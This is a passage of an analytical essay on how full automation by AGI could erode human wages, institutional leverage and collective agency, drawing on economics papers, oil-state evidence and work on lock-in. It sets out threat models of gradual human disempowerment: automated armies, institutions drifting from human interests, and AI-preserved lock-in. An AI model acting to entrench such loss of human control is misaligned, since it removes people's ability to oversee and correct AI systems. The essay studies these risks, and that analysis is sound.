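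AGI would speed up research as well as add workers, which might keep wages up for a while. Epoch AI expects this to last for many years but not forever, since productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers need only enough energy to run, so they could go on working at wages that would starve a person. Epoch AI's guess, which does not come from the model, is that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

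Restrepo replies that wages and the returns to land would still rise together, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help Maria if she owns no land. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, take a position between these two. In one of their models, wages collapse, then recover because machines also automate research, while the labour share keeps falling. But they think fixed resources will probably hold back both production and research eventually, and they don't model the two forces together.

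Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a simpler objection in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. His result compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use many machines. Moving from partial to full automation could leave them worse off than they are now, even if they would still earn more than in a world without computers.

Low wages need not mean poverty. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that labour earned about 20 times the cost of subsistence in the industrial age because it was the scarce input, which it would no longer be after AGI. The paper proposes giving workers a small part of the growing output. In the economy that produces 10,000, a 1 per cent tax would raise 100, more than everyone's wages combined. But people would then live on a transfer and depend on whoever had the power to stop it.

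### What could keep people needed

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo expects that enough compute would make up for any missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but much less so for sport. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for years, and people still follow human tournaments.

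How much work this would support depends on how people spend their money. If they spent 5 per cent of the 10,000 on human performers, cooks and carers, workers would receive 500 instead of 60. If they kept spending 5 per cent as output grew, the labour share would never reach zero. Thompson and colleagues cite ample evidence that richer consumers spend more of their income on services such as health care, entertainment and education. But this evidence doesn't show whether people would still want a human to provide those services if a machine were better and cheaper.

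Another EA Forum post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that people own the machines and will spend part of the gains on what other people produce. It adds that human workers can use new technology to become more productive, which horses never could. The author considers the argument plausible and consistent with history but concedes that it isn't a mathematical deduction. That history also comes entirely from a period when machines could do only some of the work.

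Physical work might be another exception. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for computers than the perception and movement that a toddler manages without thinking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the premise that machines can learn everything. If production multiplies cognitive and physical work together, with a weight of *β* on physical work, and machines can never do one essential physical task, labour's share of income settles at *β*. With a weight of 0.3, workers would keep 30 per cent of all income however much compute there was.

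This is correct given its assumptions, but the assumption that robots will never master the task is a strong one. If they master it thirty years after the other tasks, Restrepo's result is delayed by thirty years. The constant share also comes from the paper's type of production function, in which each input always earns a fixed proportion of income. In other functions, the proportion can rise or fall as compute grows.

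Governments could also reserve work for people, for example by requiring a human judge or a doctor's signature on every prescription. Such rules can protect jobs and wages even if the workers contribute nothing. If the doctor signs whatever the machine recommends and never catches a mistake, patients would do just as well without her. Her income depends on the law, and she could lose it if the law changed.

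*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the idea that human oversight would be a formality. It predicts that large numbers of unsupervised AI agents would use up resources producing work that only looks useful. On this view, the economy would still need people to choose the aims, check the results and accept liability. But checking is also work, and Restrepo assumes that machines can learn to do all of it, so the two papers mainly disagree about his first premise. Liability may be the best candidate for a lasting human role, since it depends on whom the courts can hold responsible, which more compute doesn't change.

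### Where things stood in late 2026

Nearly half of American workers were using AI by 2025, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists looked for effects on employment in the records of the payroll company ADP, using a sample of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

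Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 per cent in July 2025. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

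It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap survives when they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it emerged before generative AI, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

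SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings support the pattern, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the effects to AI, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. AI has probably reduced the hiring of some young workers, but nobody can yet say by how much.

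For now, AI is also creating work. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Partly because of this boom, construction firms had added 95,000 jobs in 2026 and factories 101,000. Across the economy, vacancies slightly outnumbered unemployed people.

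The labour share is the measure that has moved furthest in the direction Restrepo predicts, but most of its fall came before the current technology. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, puts it at 65 per cent in the early 1950s. The index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, implies a share of about 56.5 per cent in 2017, 53.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 53.0 per cent a year later. At the rate of that last year, the share would take about sixty years to reach zero, although there is no reason to expect a steady decline.

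Full loss of contribution is much further away than a labour share of 53 per cent might suggest, because people and machines still make each other more productive. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, output would fall by far more than 53 per cent. Compute is also scarce by Restrepo's measure. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second in total, and puts a single human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Those computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while the world has about eight billion people. The comparison is crude, since a computer needn't imitate a brain to do a job, and the stock of compute has grown since 2023. Thompson and colleagues add that many tasks machines could already do in 2025 would have cost far more to automate than to leave to people.

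## From unneeded work to lost collective agency

In Restrepo's long run, the economy would barely suffer if everyone stopped working. His model has no government in it, though, so it leaves open whether people would still control anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they probably would not. Their argument starts from a claim about why institutions serve people in the first place, and it has six steps:

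1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, and partly because they cannot run without people.
3. If AI systems take over people's roles, both influences weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may be better at earning those rewards than people were.
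5. Losing influence over one institution makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions satisfy human wants to some degree and could come to satisfy them much less, not that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

### Why institutions serve people

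People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, boycott, strike or refuse to work for a company they disapprove of. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people, even if nobody intends it, because the institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A café owner sells coffee because her customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, so most firms that want to grow have to make things that people want.

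Governments depend on people too. A government that wants a productive economy needs workers who can read, so it builds schools. It needs soldiers, so it can't treat their families too badly. It also needs officials and police officers, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Kulveit and colleagues think that the need to invest in education and the rule of law did much to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

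Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A movement that ruins the communities that join it eventually runs out of members, which limits how much harm it can do. If AI systems could keep such a movement going without human followers, that limit would disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Many explicit methods also rely on it. Strikes work because they stop production, and boycotts because the boycotters account for a noticeable share of sales. A company with a bad enough reputation has trouble hiring, unless machines can do the work. Voting seems to be the exception, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

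### How competition removes people

Suppose two insurers use AI systems to decide claims, but only the first has an employee approve every decision. If the AI system is just as accurate without the employee, the second insurer pays claims within minutes and charges less, so customers move to it. The first insurer's managers then have to drop the approvals or lose business. A few years later, hardly anyone in the industry knows how to assess a claim, and a manager who wants to check the system has to ask another AI system.

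*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process in whole companies and armed forces. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and a government that removed AI from its military would endanger the country's security.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several other pressures to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy an AI expert for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once students and firms expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so human ability declines before machines can match it.

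Keeping a person involved may not prevent the drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, considers teams of humans and AI systems that work faster than people alone but produce output that expresses different values. If those teams outcompete people working alone, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values.

However, competition pushes companies to remove human control only where it costs more than it is worth. In the insurance example, the AI system was just as accurate without the employee. If it made expensive mistakes, catching them would justify the employee's salary. A regulator could also require human approval at every insurer, so that none would lose customers to the others for having it. This is much harder between countries, because no regulator has authority over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues warn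 that if some countries limit AI to protect human influence and others don't, the most powerful economies may end up in the places where people have the least say.

### What happens to the tax base

Workers' share of tax revenue can shrink even if their pay doesn't. Suppose the government in the earlier hypothetical economy, where workers receive 60 of the 100 produced, taxes all income at 30 per cent. It collects 18 from workers and 12 from owners of capital. If machines then raise output to 10,000 while total pay stays at 60, the government collects 3,000, of which workers still pay 18.

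Workers' share of tax revenue has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A tax strike by all workers would once have left the government facing bankruptcy, but the finance minister could now ignore it.

The government also has less reason to invest in its citizens, although this effect is weaker than it first appears. Suppose a school-building programme would raise everyone's pay by a tenth. It would bring in 1.8 in extra tax both before and after the change, so if it paid for itself before, it would still do so. But the government might now earn far more by spending the money on power stations for data centres, and it could manage without the 1.8. In this example, citizens lose their leverage over the government long before investing in them stops paying for itself.

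### How the losses spread

Institutions can correct each other, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could similarly pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

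They also argue that using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. If the state replaces people's lost wages with an income, for example, citizens lose their economic leverage over the government and it gains economic leverage over them. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would avoid that, but would also let content that manipulates voters influence the government.

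These examples show that a loss of influence can spread, but not that it usually will. The tobacco case supports the opposite conclusion, since many governments eventually restricted cigarette advertising and raised cigarette taxes. Doctors, journalists and voters won that dispute against a rich industry. Kulveit and colleagues would have to reply that such people will have less influence in future, which is what they are trying to show.

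*Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes several gradual accounts, including this one, for a different assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Whether people would put up with this matters mainly for whether the loss could be reversed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome for each kind of institution.

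| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay well off, but most economic activity no longer concerns them | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities, or nobody supplies them |
| State | People vote, but AI systems advise politicians, draft laws and carry them out | The state pursues its own survival and shuts people out of its decisions |
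| Culture | Human culture flourishes but becomes marginal | People no longer shape culture or benefit from it, and it may harm them |

They compare the milder cultural outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison leaves out that those peoples lost much of their influence through violence and disease rather than gradual replacement.

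In the economy, the two outcomes correspond to Worlds C and D. The distinction is less clear for the state. A government that fed everyone well but imprisoned all its critics would fit the severe description, because Kulveit and colleagues include the loss of basic freedom in it. But it would meet its citizens' basic needs, so their world would fall between C and D.

An economy could also move from the milder outcome to the severe one without any further political decision if AI firms outbid households for land and electricity. People who had enough at the old prices may then go short, even though their incomes haven't changed.

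### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what powerful people and organisations have to gain. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, through elections or credible threats. For example, a software company offers its staff free meals and laundry to keep engineers whom its competitors would also like to hire. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of these incentives once AI systems can do everyone's work.

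This account gives human owners a larger role than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who worry more about power passing to AI systems. Drago and Laine point out that it is hard to turn money into results today. An investor has to find talented people, which is difficult unless she is talented in the same field, and the best of them often care more about their own projects than about her money. If AI systems can do the work, she can run as many copies as she can afford. People who start with nothing but ability then lose their main route to power. Those who owned a lot of capital when the change came keep their advantage and pass it on to their children.

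Collective agency would still seem to be lost if only a few people gave the orders. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that a single score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people. A world that 500 shareholders ran through AI systems might score highly for human influence as a whole, but nearly everyone in it would live as people do in World C.

Drago and Laine also connect the argument to the older idea that technology affects how much rulers need their subjects. They cite MacInnes and colleagues' account of how bronze weapons, which were effective but scarce, let small chariot-riding elites dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so rulers came to depend on large infantry armies, and both power and wealth became less concentrated.

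### Evidence from oil states

No government has ever been able to do without its people entirely. The closest cases are what political scientists call rentier states, which live off income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing a productive population. An oil field can fund a government while employing very few citizens.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross rated democracy from 0 to 10 and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how strongly this reliance predicted a country's democracy score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, its income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

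Oil had a clear negative effect. In his estimates, a country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference fits the idea that governments neglect people they don't need, because farming employs far more people than mining for the same value of exports. But it could also be because farm income mostly goes to private individuals, while governments capture the income from mines.

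Ross also tested explanations for the effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue through taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic. Adding taxation to his calculation reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so the lack of taxes may explain some of the effect but probably not most of it. He found at least limited support for two other explanations, that oil pays for repression and that it lets a country grow rich without the social changes that usually favour democracy.

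His most important qualification is in a footnote. When he controlled for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil countries may therefore be less democratic for some other reason, such as their history. Part of the effect also came from the Arabian Peninsula. Controlling for whatever else its countries have in common cut the estimate by about 60 per cent, although it remained significant.

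Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later concluded from data going back to 1800 that there was no resource curse. In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and models and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments gained control of it in the 1970s. According to *The big oil change*, Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they assumed that the relationship between oil and democracy had stayed the same for two centuries. If this is right, a valuable resource harms democracy only once the government receives the money from it.

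A later paper, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. This could reflect a worldwide trend, but the declining producers' democracy scores also rose relative to the rest of the sample, by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years and by about 20 points among larger producers. These results partly answer the objection about history, since a country's distant past doesn't change when its oil production falls.

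But the effect isn't universal. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a curse only when they did not control for earlier institutions that promote democracy. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti found that the effect of a discovery differs between countries. Drago and Laine summarize this result as a decline in democracy in most countries but no harm to those that were already fairly democratic. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that a huge oil discovery in Guyana had not transformed politics in the way the theory suggests.

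*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that there is still no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists, but there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) also considers the evidence for that narrower claim robust. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. In Ross's 2001 estimates, an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its initial income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

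### Threats and the right to vote

Oil states also differ in how well their people live. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Neither ruler needed his subjects' taxes, but Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the ruler of Oman did.

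In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained in a similar way why nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain times. The elite can promise them higher spending, but everyone knows it could cut the spending once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because they keep their influence over taxes in calmer years. Britain's reforms of 1832 and 1867 followed periods of unrest.

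On this theory, elites shared power because people could revolt, whether or not those people paid much tax. It doesn't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody there expected them to revolt. Even where the theory explains why elites granted the vote, it doesn't follow that they would take it back if the threat disappeared. Many democracies have gone decades without a serious threat of revolution and still hold elections. That may be because people value elections for their own sake, or because politicians fear the backlash if they cancelled one.

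### How far an automated state would resemble an oil state

An automated state could depend on its people less than any oil state has. Oil governments still need soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and a ruler can fall if they desert him. Drago and Laine stress that AI and robots could do these jobs too. Surveillance could also reveal a revolt before it began, which would remove the threat of an uprising that seems to have helped the people of Oman. Finally, oil states have a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, because oil runs out, but an automated state would have no such reason.

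Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Most oil states were poor or undemocratic when the oil money arrived, whereas some of the first heavily automated states would probably be rich democracies. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil. It now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, and Drago and Laine call it one of the wealthiest countries in the world. But Norway is only limited evidence, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians still work.

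Even the tax comparison is imperfect, because the rentier-state literature is mainly about money that foreigners pay to a government for its oil, while an automated state would probably tax the profits of AI companies. Ross counted taxes on profits together with taxes on personal income, so a state funded entirely by these companies could look like a heavily taxed society in his data. If taxation leads to representation because governments have to bargain with whoever pays, the companies would get the representation, and the government might be accountable to them rather than to citizens.

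### If people owned the machines

The simplest way for people to keep their economic power would be to own the machines. In the economy that produces 10,000, if every citizen held an equal share of the machines, citizens would receive nearly all the income and could buy nearly everything the machines produced. Companies would have at least as much reason to please them as they do now. People could therefore lose their wages without losing their influence as consumers, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people prosperous.

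They doubt that it would keep them in control, and cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the example shows the danger of owning the wrong assets. An aristocrat who had held shares in every mill and railway as well as his land would have done much better. Aristocrats who lost their political influence also mostly stayed comfortable, so their loss was relative.

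Most people own too little capital to live on, and they would have to acquire more while they still had wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income as automation nears completion. The result depends partly on the balance between displacement, which shrinks the set of tasks that need people, and augmentation, which makes people more productive at the remaining tasks. A family has time to save enough from its earnings only while augmentation keeps pace with displacement.

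The more serious problem is that a share is a legal claim, which is worth something only while courts recognise it and someone enforces their judgments. If the state no longer needs the shareholders, they have to rely on it to keep respecting their property. Broad ownership would therefore protect people's economic power only if the political part of the argument were wrong.

### Pensioners and the vote

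Votes and rights don't depend on work. Most pensioners no longer do paid work, yet in many countries politicians compete for their votes and governments pay them generous benefits. Children and severely disabled people also have rights regardless of what they produce. If governments served only the people they needed, we would expect them to treat all these groups far worse.

One reply is that even when a government doesn't need someone's work, as with the retired bus driver, it still needs the workers around that person. Those workers have elderly parents, expect to grow old themselves and would be furious if their government abolished pensions. This reply is hard to test, because almost everyone without a job is related to someone with one.

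Another reply is that elections may continue but have less influence over decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts a system in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while automated processes make the decisions that matter. It argues that public debate moves from one outrage to the next and comes to look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. Citizens then get worse at judging what the AI systems do, until they can no longer challenge it. Each step is plausible, but this is a proposed mechanism, and better public debate or effective courts could interrupt it.

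The vote also depends on people who carry out its results. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey. An automated army would obey whoever controlled it, and if that were one politician, the vote would be nearly worthless. But engineers could also build the army to follow only constitutional orders. Elections might then be safer than they are today, because human soldiers sometimes carry out coups. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the first possibility. While people still run the armed forces, they can influence which of the two comes about.

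### AI systems as representatives

If institutions become too fast and complicated for people, loyal AI systems could act for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. Your delegate might read every bill before parliament, explain the ones that affect you and negotiate with the tax office. Relying on it this heavily need not disempower you. According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to AI isn't disempowering in itself, but becomes so when, for example, it distorts a person's beliefs or leads them to value judgments that aren't authentically their own.

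You would have to trust the delegate, however. In the model behind *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a benevolent adviser can make up for some of the power a person loses by listening to it. But as the adviser's influence grows, the person can be sure of achieving less, regardless of what it tells them. A good delegate would therefore leave its client better off, but less able to cope if it stopped being good.

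Another limit is that even a perfectly loyal AI delegate would not replace the power people had from being needed. Similarly, a lawyer with a penniless client can find every clause that favours him and stop the other side from cheating him, but she can't make the other side need anything he has. AI delegates could still help people use the power they have left, and perhaps organise it better than they do now.

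### Legislating early

While citizens still have votes and economic leverage, they could use them to push for a tax on AI profits and a fund that pays everyone a dividend, both written into the constitution. Norway's experience supports acting early, because its institutions were strong before the oil revenue arrived.

Drago and Laine doubt that this will happen. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have only come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. They also expect countries that tax AI heavily to fall behind those that don't. But the historical evidence mostly concerns taking wealth from people who already have it. A claim on future profits may be easier to agree on, particularly if the profits will be enormous and nobody yet knows who will receive them.

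Even a generous law has to survive after the people who passed it have lost their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson found the same problem with promises to the poor, which were believable only if the poor kept some power to enforce them. A monthly government payment gives people money but no such power. A law that gave them voting shares in AI companies and a veto over the use of automated forces would give them more. That law could still fail, but quietly undoing it would be harder for a government than letting a payment fall behind prices.

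### How much depends on being needed

The argument depends mostly on the premise that institutions serve people largely because they need them. If that is true, people have good reason to worry about becoming unnecessary, even if their property is secure and they can vote. If institutions instead serve people mainly because of laws, habits and the values of those in charge, the end of useful work would weaken collective agency but need not destroy it.

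The evidence moderately supports this premise for authoritarian governments. Oil income helps such governments survive, countries tend to become more democratic as that income declines, and rulers who fear their people seem to treat them better. The support is weak for established democracies. Oil has done them little visible harm, but they have all still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so their record can't show what would happen if they needed none of these.

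The research on revolts and voting rights also suggests that the argument puts too much emphasis on economic contribution. People whose work had no market value could still be dangerous to ignore if they served in the army, ran the police and could shut down the power grid. If machines took over those roles, people could be powerless even while they still did useful work. The argument treats economic contribution and the ability to threaten a government together because full automation would remove both, but governments could automate offices and farms long before they automated the army and police. Whether people lose collective agency once their work is unneeded probably depends more on whether governments automate those forces than on the labour share.

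## Whether the loss could be reversed

Spaniards had almost no say over their government from 1939 until General Franco died in 1975. Three years later they approved a democratic constitution. The dictatorship ruined many lives, but Spain lost about four decades of self-government, not its whole future. World C would likewise be a bad era if it ended after forty years.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to restore it. Disempowerment isn't permanent in a country whose parliament could still vote to replace its AI systems and enforce the decision, even if it never holds that vote. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that no period without recovery, even a century, can establish that the loss is permanent. Anyone who calls it permanent has to explain what would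 keep preventing recovery afterwards.

### How small the chance of recovery must be

Suppose that people have the same chance *p* of regaining control every year. The probability that the loss outlasts *n* years is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of recovery each year | Loss outlasts a century | Loss outlasts a millennium | Average length of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |
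| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

A yearly chance of 1 per cent sounds hopeless to anyone living through the loss, but it makes a loss of a thousand years almost impossible. Even 10,000 years could be a small part of humanity's future. If humanity would otherwise last *T* years, the share of that time it can expect to spend without control is

$$\frac{1-e^{-pT}}{pT}$$

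Suppose that *T* is a million years, that every year under human control is worth the same, and that years in World C are worth nothing. The loss would then destroy half of the future's expected value, Greaves's looser threshold, only if the yearly chance of recovery were below about 1 in 630,000. Her stricter threshold of 90 per cent would require a chance below about 1 in 4.7 million. If humanity would last only 10,000 years anyway, 1 in 6,300 would be low enough for the looser threshold. Assuming that years in World C are worth nothing favours the claim. Comfortable lives there are presumably worth something, so the chance would have to be smaller still.

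If the chance of recovery each year stays constant, people eventually recover, provided humanity survives long enough. A permanent loss is more plausible if the chance keeps falling. If it starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, it halves about every 34 years, and the probability that people never recover is about 61 per cent. If they do recover, it will most likely be within the first century.

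The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process that could reduce the chance of recovery, in which short periods of entrenchment turn into longer ones. A world government that was secure for ten years might, for example, spend them building a surveillance system that kept it secure for another fifty. To cause an existential catastrophe, a mechanism therefore has to bring the yearly chance of recovery close to zero and keep it there, rather than only make recovery slow or difficult.

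### Lost skills

People who let machines do a job may forget how to do it themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

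The difference of six percentage points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Because the study compares two periods, a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The result makes it plausible that even experts lose skills quickly, but the study didn't test whether the doctors would recover their skill if they went back to working without AI.

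*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study recovery after people have lost nearly all of a skill. Recovery takes longer when they have less remaining capacity to relearn. Reducing this capacity from 0.25, a value meant for individuals, to 0.01, a value meant for whole institutions, lengthens recovery from 28 to 78 of the model's time units. The paper calls dependence "practically irreversible" when the institutional value is small, although the skill still recovers in the model at 0.01. It recommends training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep the institutional value above about 0.10.

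The paper also compares societies with organisms that lose the genes for functions a symbiotic partner performs for them. Unlike these organisms, people can relearn what they have lost from textbooks, recordings and perhaps AI tutors. Humanity also acquired all its skills the first time without any of these aids.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle than forgetting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take so much money for so long that institutions would rationally spend it on AI instead. The paper leaves the location of this threshold as a research question. Even beyond it, a society could decide to pay. Countries already spend heavily on armies they hope never to use, and they could also maintain a reserve of human engineers and administrators. The loss of skills would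 be permanent only if something else stopped people from deciding to pay to rebuild them.

A formal right to take back control can be worthless for a while if nobody is able to use it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that having the option to resume control is different from having the capacity to do so. A board may have the right to dismiss the AI system running its factory, but it lacks the capacity to take over if nobody else could run the factory immediately.

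### Dependence on systems nobody understands

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make some institutions too complicated for people to follow. If machines alone could interpret the laws, for example, people could suffer harms they couldn't easily recognise, let alone correct.

Nobody understands the whole of today's economy, yet governments still change tax rates and break up monopolies. Understanding the whole matters less than being able to tell how a system affects people and to replace it without losing what it provides. If AI systems ran a city's water supply, food deliveries and hospitals, switching them all off at once would kill people, but replacing them one at a time over twenty years might not. Dependence is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden exit than against a slow one, but a slow exit requires people to stay in charge for decades.

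The loss would be harder to reverse if every country depended on the same AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity's resilience has historically rested on having many parts that fail for different reasons. Suppose 200 countries have lost control of their institutions and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of regaining it. The probability that at least one succeeds within a year is 87 per cent. If they all rely on the same AI systems and face the same obstacle, that probability could be as low as 1 per cent. One country's success wouldn't restore humanity's control, but other countries could copy its methods and ask it for help.

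### The end of strikes and revolts

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and economies have done terrible things, but note that those systems still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Full automation would remove this limit, along with the threat of strikes and revolts.

Losing leverage over the government is a more serious obstacle than losing skills, because people can't regain it by studying. It also blocks other kinds of recovery, since a population that wanted to retrain its engineers or replace its AI systems would need some way to make the government agree.

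However, it closes only the routes to recovery that rely on pressure. Spain became a democracy partly because members of the old regime, including the king Franco had chosen as his successor, helped to dismantle it. If people commanded the automated forces in World C, one of their successors might also decide to share power. The chance of recovery would stay near zero for thousands of years only if every later ruler refused or the system stopped rulers from changing it. If no person commanded the forces, recovery would depend on the AI systems' goals and whether those goals ever changed.

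### Institutions that AI could preserve

An institution's goals can change because rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret the rules. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these sources of change. They think an institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

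They argue that people have always passed on their values imperfectly, but a computer can store an entire AI mind, correct copying errors and keep duplicates in many places. An institution could use such a mind to judge new situations by its founders' standards.

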